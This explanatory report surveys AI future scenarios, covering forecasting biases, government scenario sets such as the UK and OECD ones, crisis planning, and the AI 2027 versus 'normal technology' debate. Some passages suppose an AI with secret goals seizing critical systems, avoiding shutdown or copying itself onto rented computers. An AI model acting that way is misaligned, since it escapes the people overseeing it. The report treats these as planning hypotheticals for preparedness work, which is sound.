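How a survey divides up the future also affects the probabilities people give. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The questions are equivalent, but the first suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models such judgements mathematically, the answers were pulled towards one half in the first case and one seventh in the second.

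Psychologists call this partition dependence. Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans and called the replication mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the originals.

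Forecasts for the five worlds could depend a lot on how the options are divided. A person who knew nothing and spread her probability evenly over the list would give each world 20 percent. If she instead answered Aaronson and Barak's three questions in order, with even odds each time, she would give AI-Fizzle 50 percent and the other four worlds 12.5 percent each. If the list split AI-Dystopia into a chaotic and an authoritarian version, as one of their readers did, spreading probability evenly over it would raise the total for bad worlds from 40 to 50 percent.

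Real forecasters know something about the subject, so partition dependence should affect them less. In the Metaculus figures, all five worlds are within nine points of 20 percent, which could result from partition dependence, from averaging people who strongly disagree, or from forecasters being uncertain. A designer could check for partition dependence by asking some people to forecast the five listed worlds and others to answer the three questions, then comparing the answers. The creator of a Manifold market about how advanced AI might turn out well simply warned traders that splitting one option into many makes people give it more total probability.

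### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Adding detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active philosophy student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of respondents chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

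Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem because each participant saw only one version. In 1982, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group's estimate was about three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

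Detailed AI scenarios can seem more likely than they are. A story with five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, has only a 33 percent chance of coming true. Readers who find each step plausible may put the chance of the whole story closer to 80 percent. *AI 2027* runs this risk because it tells its story in great detail. Details also cause problems for Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Their description of Futurama includes the detail that almost nobody treats AI systems as sentient. If that is a requirement, Futurama is less likely than it sounds, and a prosperous future in which a third of people think their assistants have feelings doesn't belong to any class. If it isn't, a judge has to decide which details matter.

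Metaculus forecasters seem to have broken the same rule of probability as a group. Alexander noticed in January 2024 that they gave Paperclipalypse an 11 percent chance by 2050, but on the site's direct question they gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 only a 1.5 percent chance. A vivid story about how AI might kill everyone could explain part of the difference. Partition dependence doesn't obviously explain it, since a yes-or-no question should pull people towards 50 percent, well above the 20 percent suggested by a list of five outcomes. Alexander guessed that different people had answered the two questions. If so, each forecaster may have been consistent, but a reader who saw only one of the figures would still get a very different idea of the danger from a reader who saw only the other.

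### Experts' early record

Forecasts about classes of futures won't resolve for years, but some narrower questions about AI already have. In a LEAP survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

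This is a large miss on a small test. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. AI capability therefore improved less than the jump from one correct answer to five suggests.

In a September 2025 paper, the Institute found that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. But the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because someone who underestimates AI progress in general will be wrong about all four.

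The experts may have been too cautious about mathematics as well. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions. OpenAI's 2026 Navier-Stokes result concerns one of those problems. If the version OpenAI solved satisfies LEAP's wording, AI met the forecast's condition 14 years before the deadline.

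These results are a reason to give the moderate and rapid scenarios somewhat more probability than the experts did, since those scenarios are about what AI can do. They are much weaker evidence about growth, jobs or human welfare, because someone who was wrong about a programming test could still be right that hospitals will be slow to buy robots.

Scoring may be most useful for deciding which experts to trust. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, so knowing whom to trust could narrow the range considerably. The Institute plans to identify who did best on questions like the programming test and see what they believe about other topics. That would give long-range forecasts an indirect track record, although skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting whether people will be better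 off.

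## The scenario sets that governments and international bodies use

Official scenario sets usually come without probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasts. Governments use them to check whether a policy would still work if the future differed from what officials expect. Scenarios for that purpose can overlap and leave gaps, but they should include the futures in which the policy would fail.

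### From a list of uncertainties to a few futures

Planners usually begin by listing what could affect the future of AI. They pick the factors that would matter most and are hardest to predict, and build scenarios by combining the ways these could turn out. Population ageing, for example, will affect jobs in 2030, but it is fairly predictable, so it should be the same in every scenario.

If planners choose two uncertainties and consider two extremes of each, they get four futures. A small country's two uncertainties might be the pace of AI progress (fast or slow) and the number of companies that control the best systems (few or many). Four futures are easy to remember and discuss. But planners have to ignore every other uncertainty, such as whether the systems are safe, or tie it to one of the two they chose.

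The choice of uncertainties also limits which policies the scenarios can test. Costa and Aparicio used software to sort academic papers into six topics, then rated each topic's impact and uncertainty. They rated the impact of all six as high, so they chose by uncertainty alone and kept digital education, renewable energy and financial technology. The six topics did not include jobs or the safety of AI, so the resulting scenarios are of little use to a labour ministry.

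Using more axes avoids some of this, but each new axis doubles the number of combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the British government's scientific advisers handled this problem in 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, they chose five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations of extremes. They compared every extreme with every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The five were therefore not selected as the most likely futures or as an even sample of the 32.

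Planners who start from two axes don't always end up with four scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used the pace of AI progress and how widely the power to develop AI is spread as its axes, but according to AI World it wrote five scenarios. The axes helped it think of different futures, but they don't give each one a distinct position.

### The UK's five scenarios

The Office published its new set in June 2026. It separated job losses from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties, and largely rewrote the earlier scenarios. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty:

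| | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI adds little to growth and most jobs survive. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best commercial ones, which benefits both businesses and criminals. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and decades of scientific progress happen in a few years. But the leading AI has secretly acquired its own goals and already controls critical systems.

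Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different results. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise its work, firms mostly use it to produce more, and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. British growth also falls, because people without jobs spend less and much of the profit goes abroad.

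The scores describe the plausible range for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code. No scenario in the set comes close to one in which progress stops.

The Government Office for Science lets readers judge whether its scenarios are good or bad. It suggests that officials ask which scenario is best for the UK or for their own department, and whether people in another part of the world would choose differently. It has also given the scenarios more neutral names. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy". It added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities.

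Some of the axes still contain judgements about what is good. A low security score means severe and widespread malfunctions and misuse, which almost nobody would want. But high adoption could be good or bad, depending on what people use AI for.

The only scenario with the most capable AI also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. No scenario resembles Aaronson and Barak's Singularia, so an official who read all five might conclude that very fast progress always leads to a loss of control, a claim the Office doesn't make.

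There is also no scenario in which AI becomes very capable but few organisations use it. The Office admits that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more adoption, and that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. Many economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had something close to this missing scenario in mind when they predicted near-normal growth despite rapid AI progress.

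All five scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The bad scenarios are therefore not predictions of what will happen if the government acts.

Only the outlook to 2040 mentions the most extreme outcome, that Take-Off could pose an existential threat. The government's 2023 paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI* had concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out such a threat, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. Such a threat would require AI to outpace safety measures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The AI in Take-Off has done much of this by 2030.

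### The OECD's four rates of progress

The OECD set has a single axis, which is how fast AI's abilities improve. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four possibilities for 2030:

- **Progress stalls.** AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, as it could in 2025, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- **Progress slows.** AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
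- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month, provided they are entirely digital.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, though robots still largely lag behind.

Each scenario has scores for nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. A score of 5 means roughly human level. If progress continues, problem-solving rises from 2 to 4 and the ability to handle objects from 2 to 3. If progress accelerates, AI scores 5 on everything except the two physical abilities, where it scores 4.

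A single axis hides differences between these abilities, so Hobbs and colleagues add variants. In "Digital-Only AI", progress continues on cognitive tasks but robots barely improve, which would affect accountants far more than plumbers. In "Forgetful AI", the systems are creative and can do tasks with many steps but struggle to retain anything new.

Superintelligence is also a variant of the accelerating progress scenario, not a separate scenario. Some of the experts the OECD consulted thought it plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within several decades. Most of their expectations fell in the two middle scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and note that one scenario could follow another, for example if progress continued until 2027 and then stalled.

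The scores don't show whether a future is good or bad, because they cover only what AI can do. A separate OECD expert group had instead begun by describing desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for ways to reach the good ones and avoid the bad ones (OECD, 2024).

Scenarios about the rate of progress can go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. For the OECD's scenario of continued progress, they assumed that the length of software task AI can complete would keep doubling about every seven months, reaching 24 days by mid-2030. But the length had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR has since measured a doubling about every four months. At that speed, AI would reach 24 days by the end of 2027, about two and a half years earlier than in the scenario, even if a "day" means 24 hours of work.

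The assumption behind the accelerating scenario can't hold for long either. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling happens 10 percent faster than the one before. If the first takes seven months, all later doublings together fit into about six years, however many there are. Task length would become infinite in the early 2030s, so the calculation can only describe a few years.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a similar range for 2030, from a plateau to rapid acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues drew on discussions with the report's writing team, so the report doesn't independently confirm the OECD's range.

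### Futures for jobs and for a central bank

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, from January 2026, uses the classic method of two axes. One axis is how fast AI advances, and the other is how well prepared workers are:

| | Workers prepared | Workers unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Gradual AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

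The Forum doesn't use good versus bad as an axis, but its preparation axis is nearly equivalent, because the futures with prepared workers sound better than the others. This assumes that training largely determines whether AI is good for workers, which is plausible only while people still have tasks that machines can't do. Otherwise, workers who had trained for new jobs would have no jobs to take.

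Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, used only two scenarios in his February 2025 speech *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*. In one, AI brings gradual but widespread productivity gains, and in the other it transforms the economy. The two differ mainly in magnitude, and either could have good and bad effects. A central bank has good reason to focus on magnitude, since it has to know how much the economy can produce whether or not people like the result.

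The main sets compare as follows:

| | Axes | Valence | Most extreme futures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | Mostly left to the reader | An AI with hidden goals controls critical systems | Testing policies across government |
| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | Pace of progress | Absent | A plateau, and superintelligence as a variant | Giving governments a common baseline |
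| World Economic Forum | Pace of progress, workers' preparation | Implied by preparation | Mass displacement of workers | Planning for jobs |
| Barr, Federal Reserve | Size of economic change | Left open | A transformed economy | Thinking through economic effects |

### A worked case

Suppose a government is preparing for job losses and considers two of the UK scenarios, Slow Burn and Transformation Economy. It has three options, with these invented net benefits in billions of pounds:

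| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Link tax and benefit records | +1 | +3 |
| Start a large retraining scheme now | −8 | +20 |
| Prepare the scheme and wait for a trigger | −1 | +14 |

Linking the records lets the government find people who have lost their jobs and pay them within days. Planners call such a measure robust because it helps in both scenarios, and in an ordinary recession too, so the government can go ahead without estimating how likely each one is.

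The retraining scheme is worthwhile only if many people lose their jobs. Starting it now benefits the government on average only if the chance of the Transformation Economy scenario is above 29 percent. Preparing it, which means passing the law and signing up colleges but not yet paying for courses, is worthwhile if the chance is above 7 percent. Starting immediately is better than preparing and waiting only if the chance is above 54 percent. Two ministers who put the chance at 10 and 50 percent can therefore agree to prepare the scheme and wait.

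They also have to agree on the trigger. They might start the scheme if vacancies for junior office jobs fall 20 percent further than other vacancies for two quarters in a row. Comparing them with other vacancies makes an ordinary recession less likely to set off the trigger. Some false alarms will still happen. If the trigger went off wrongly in a quarter of Slow Burn futures, the average loss in Slow Burn would be £2.75 billion, much less than the £8 billion lost by starting now.

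An early warning that is sometimes wrong may be better than a reliable one that comes too late. In Transformation Economy, job losses are large and sudden from 2029. If colleges need a year to set up courses, a government that waits for unemployment to rise will have little to offer the first people to lose their jobs.

The Government Office for Science advises officials to test a plan against each scenario, look for actions that several scenarios have in common, and ask what they would have to measure to know which future was coming. It also suggests testing plans against shocks, such as safety checks failing because nobody can evaluate a general system for every use.

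### Leaving out the extremes, or keeping them

A planner who leaves out an extreme future effectively gives it a probability of zero. Avin warns that when governments gather expert advice, they tend to avoid areas of high uncertainty or disagreement, though these may need the most attention. Participants in the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments should prepare for the full range of futures, including the possibility that developers build superintelligence within five years.

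The UK's National Security Risk Assessment omits emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or have a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The two-year horizon would exclude an AI danger expected in the 2030s, even though preparing for it might take longer than two years. The likelihood limit is less of an obstacle, since even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 7,500 per year, or 13 times the limit.

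Leaving out the low end also has drawbacks. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the five scenarios for its own work, it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the country should use it. But in Slow Burn, one of the scenarios it dropped, public opposition keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare even though the systems are quite capable. A department that leaves out this scenario won't find out whether its plans depend on patients accepting AI.

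Including an extreme scenario can also distort a plan. Suppose a health service wants AI to run its hospitals' scheduling, supplies and equipment. This might help patients in four of the UK's scenarios, but in Take-Off it would give a hostile system control of the hospitals. A government that accepts only policies that work in every scenario would reject the plan because of Take-Off, although nobody has said how likely Take-Off is. Patients in the other four scenarios would then lose the benefits.

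It may be better to change the policy. Hospitals could use the AI but keep enough trained staff and equipment to manage without it. This would also help in Augmented Growth, where many workers can't do their jobs when the AI fails. Considering Take-Off would then have helped identify a weakness that also matters in milder futures.

Officials may also give an extreme scenario too much weight by accident, for instance by treating the five scenarios as equally likely. Endy's "half pipe of doom" is another risk, since a team that spends most of its workshop on a secretly hostile AI may have little time left for the criminals in Open Frontier.

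### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what a government must be able to do. For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself onto rented computers in a commercial data centre. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it has the legal power to have the computers switched off.

The method still needs scenarios, but each describes a specific crisis, not the whole world. Mengesha and colleagues' library has 28, in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they looked for scenarios with different combinations of three features, such as whether anybody intended the harm, so that one kind of crisis wouldn't dominate. American emergency planners had mistakenly let terrorism dominate in the 2000s, when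 it was the subject of 12 of their 15 national planning scenarios.

Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each crisis, raters judge:

1. whether the capability is relevant;
2. whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation;
3. whether anything else could replace it;
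4. how much it would help;
5. how much harm it would do to others.

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the crises in which a capability helps without serious side effects. A worst-case rule counts only the existential crises in which nothing could replace the capability.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under nearly every rule. If this result held up, a government could start with these measures before deciding how cautious it wanted to be. One easy step would be to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis in advance.

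The ranking changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions would do so in 4 percent of crises, or about one of the 28. Containing an AI system already in use would do so in 32 percent, the highest share. General capabilities rank high under the no-regret rule because almost every response needs somebody in charge. A government that followed only this rule could coordinate its response very well but be unable to stop the system.

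Capabilities can also depend on each other. In the pilot, some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 capabilities, so a gap in any one of those 12 could make the response fail. Only one of the 13 seemed easy to improvise.

The pilot is too small to support a particular ranking. It covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and members of the research team rated each one at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues avoid probabilities by counting every crisis equally, so adding five more cyberattacks to the library would raise the ranking of capabilities that help against cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the choice of crises acts as a hidden set of weights.

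Planning by capability also doesn't remove the uncertainty about how AI will develop. Every crisis in the library could happen in at least two of the UK's five scenarios, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that expected slow progress would have less reason to pay for the expensive capabilities now. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the list when agreed warning signs appear, but they don't set triggers for investment, so a government would have to choose its own.

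## How scenario classes affect policy and public expectations

People who publish AI scenarios usually hope to change something, such as a law, a company's plans or what voters worry about. Effects on the public are the easiest to test, because researchers can show different scenarios to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Nobody can run such experiments on a finance ministry or the stock market, so claims about officials and investors rest on weaker evidence.

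### Two stories about one technology

*AI 2027*, a widely read account of AI's future, came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It follows an imaginary company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes the plot as an arms race between the United States and China, with corporate espionage and a build-up of weapons. Readers can choose an ending in which AI wipes out humanity or one in which the company slows down and people keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would help people prepare.

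Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a very different account in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

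On Silver's scale, *AI 2027* is at level 10, and "normal technology" is at about level 8, with electricity and the internet. Either future could turn out well or badly. In *AI 2027*, whether humanity survives depends on a decision about whether to slow down, so the story leaves little room for mixed results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect mixed results. They think AI will probably cause inequality and other harms like those of earlier technologies, and that its benefits will depend on governments removing obstacles to its use.

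Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because better AI methods have to become products, and organisations then have to learn to use them. For example, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help give an early warning. They also note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. They think change would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so high test scores can't refute their view. Hospitals and law firms reorganising around AI within a few years would be much better evidence against it.

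### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the story *AI 2027*, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI scores 85 percent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

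The 65 percent figure is an average across categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of those are about computing power, and the graders didn't want that category to dominate the result.

A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, that would take about 49 months, until mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff as well, the AI Futures Project expects the whole transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

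*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that reality was about a month behind the scenario in the autumn of 2025. The other assessment, that progress was running at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, implies a lag of about two months after six months, so the two differ by only about a month.

Later evidence is harder to compare with the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was also 1.9, but it was based on benchmark scores and was lower when METR included other companies. Progress could be roughly on the scenario's schedule at Anthropic and behind it at the other companies.

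Grading a scenario in this way treats it partly as a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if each is unlikely. The dates in AI 2027 were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing. By the time it came out, three of its authors had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, so readers who took 2027 for the authors' best guess were already wrong by one to four years.

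### From a label to a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for dealing with AI's risks into four groups. Protecting institutions such as the free press, building government expertise, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems should help whatever AI becomes. The fourth group, which includes promoting competition and the open release of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously, while preparing to change course.

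"AI as Normal Technology" opposes most "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. The paper accepts that nonproliferation seems appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence is coming, because governments could watch a handful of developers. But if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation leaves much of the economy dependent on a few models, and a weakness in one could expose everyone who uses it.

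The policies also differ because the two accounts identify different sources of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks come mainly from how people use AI. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen inside a company, so rules for hospitals or banks that use AI would come too late. *AI 2027* presents alignment as extremely important for AI that advanced because other ways of controlling it would probably fail.

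However, people who classify AI differently can support the same policies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal. On this view, adversaries will gain dangerous new abilities, so slowing the development of defences would be a mistake.

The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but thinks AI's dangers make it abnormal. He can understand treating AI as normal and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their claims about jobs and misuse have different grounds. AI's effect on jobs depends on how fast organisations adopt it. Its danger in the hands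 of criminals depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. AI could therefore change the economy slowly but cause harm quickly, and calling it "normal" obscures this difference.

Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose strong restrictions, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would gain little time unless governments kept tightening them. But a few months could matter a great deal if hospitals and power companies used that time to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They admit that governments have done little to improve resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

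### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. They use "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Their most important shared views are:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
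- Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

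Much of the dispute is therefore about the probability of one scenario, strong AGI within ten years. By the time of the joint essay, the three *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their median forecasts to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, but auditing and whistleblower protection don't require one.

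Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. The joint essay also says that in early 2029 AI will probably still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result came less than a year after the essay. The result relied on earlier human work, so it is debatable whether AI produced it independently, but the prediction now looks much less safe.

### Have officials acted on these stories?

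There is little direct evidence that *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* changed an official decision. *On different worldviews* repeats a report that JD Vance, the US vice president, has read *AI 2027*, but reading it would not mean he changed a policy because of it. The World Bank's website hosts Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, which include advice for policymakers. In a May 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali used the label to argue for familiar tools such as research funding and regulated competition. He was especially concerned that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market.

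The use of official scenario sets is better documented, since the UK health department adapted one for its own planning. To tell whether the scenarios affected its decisions, we would still need to know what officials would have decided without them.

Surveys of officials could help show how scenario classes affect policy, but they are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials.

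In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) look for the influence of scenarios in laws and official documents. They point to the 2023 US executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. They think the threshold reflects a belief that more computing power means more danger. But a regulator might choose computing power simply because it is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviewing the people involved.

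### Do catastrophe stories distract the public?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed, and *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that made the same complaint.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York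 Times* so that the three sets would differ only in content. A control group read nothing.

Participants then rated the risks. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group:

| Question | Study | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential catastrophe? | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
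| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Can AI cause present harms? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| How likely are present harms? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| How large would their impact be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would produce a few "significant" results by chance. The only sign of distraction is the lower rating for the impact of present harms in May, which disappeared in the larger June study. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. The rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point on the five-point scale. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

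The experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because survey respondents can rate two risks highly, while a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Catastrophe stories could take money away from work on present harms even if they didn't reduce anyone's concern about those harms.

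Worrying about extinction also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the story. They think people care more about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

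A story might have more effect if it were about the reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives under a different policy. In an experiment with 894 people on protecting satellites from hackers, the system changed policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than an expert's story on the same topic, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile. In a similar experiment with 1,007 people on science funding, the difference was only 0.16, and the system's effect was not significant when compared with writing about something unrelated. Neither experiment was about AI futures, but the results suggest that a personal story can be much more persuasive on some subjects than on others.

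### Does expecting a good future reduce support for rules?

Many people who are hopeful about AI also want more regulation of it. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 US citizens in early 2026, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it. They may want rules because they think AI is worth developing carefully.

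The wording of a question could also affect support for rules, though the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for oversight held up across different framings of the question. Voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, which is a reason for caution, but it paired most policy options with the strongest objections to them.

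Some newer experiments also measure what people do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and recorded whether respondents signed online petitions. The survey found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action, although most people knew little about AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered for June 2026, randomly assigns people one of three videos and records whether they sign up for training. The trial could show whether a story about the future changes people's plans as well as their opinions.

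### Did an essay move the stock market?

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a speculative note about an economic crisis caused by AI's success, in which job losses and falling spending reinforce each other. Beckworth and Halperin discussed this spiral in their podcast interview. Reports credited the note with moving share prices.

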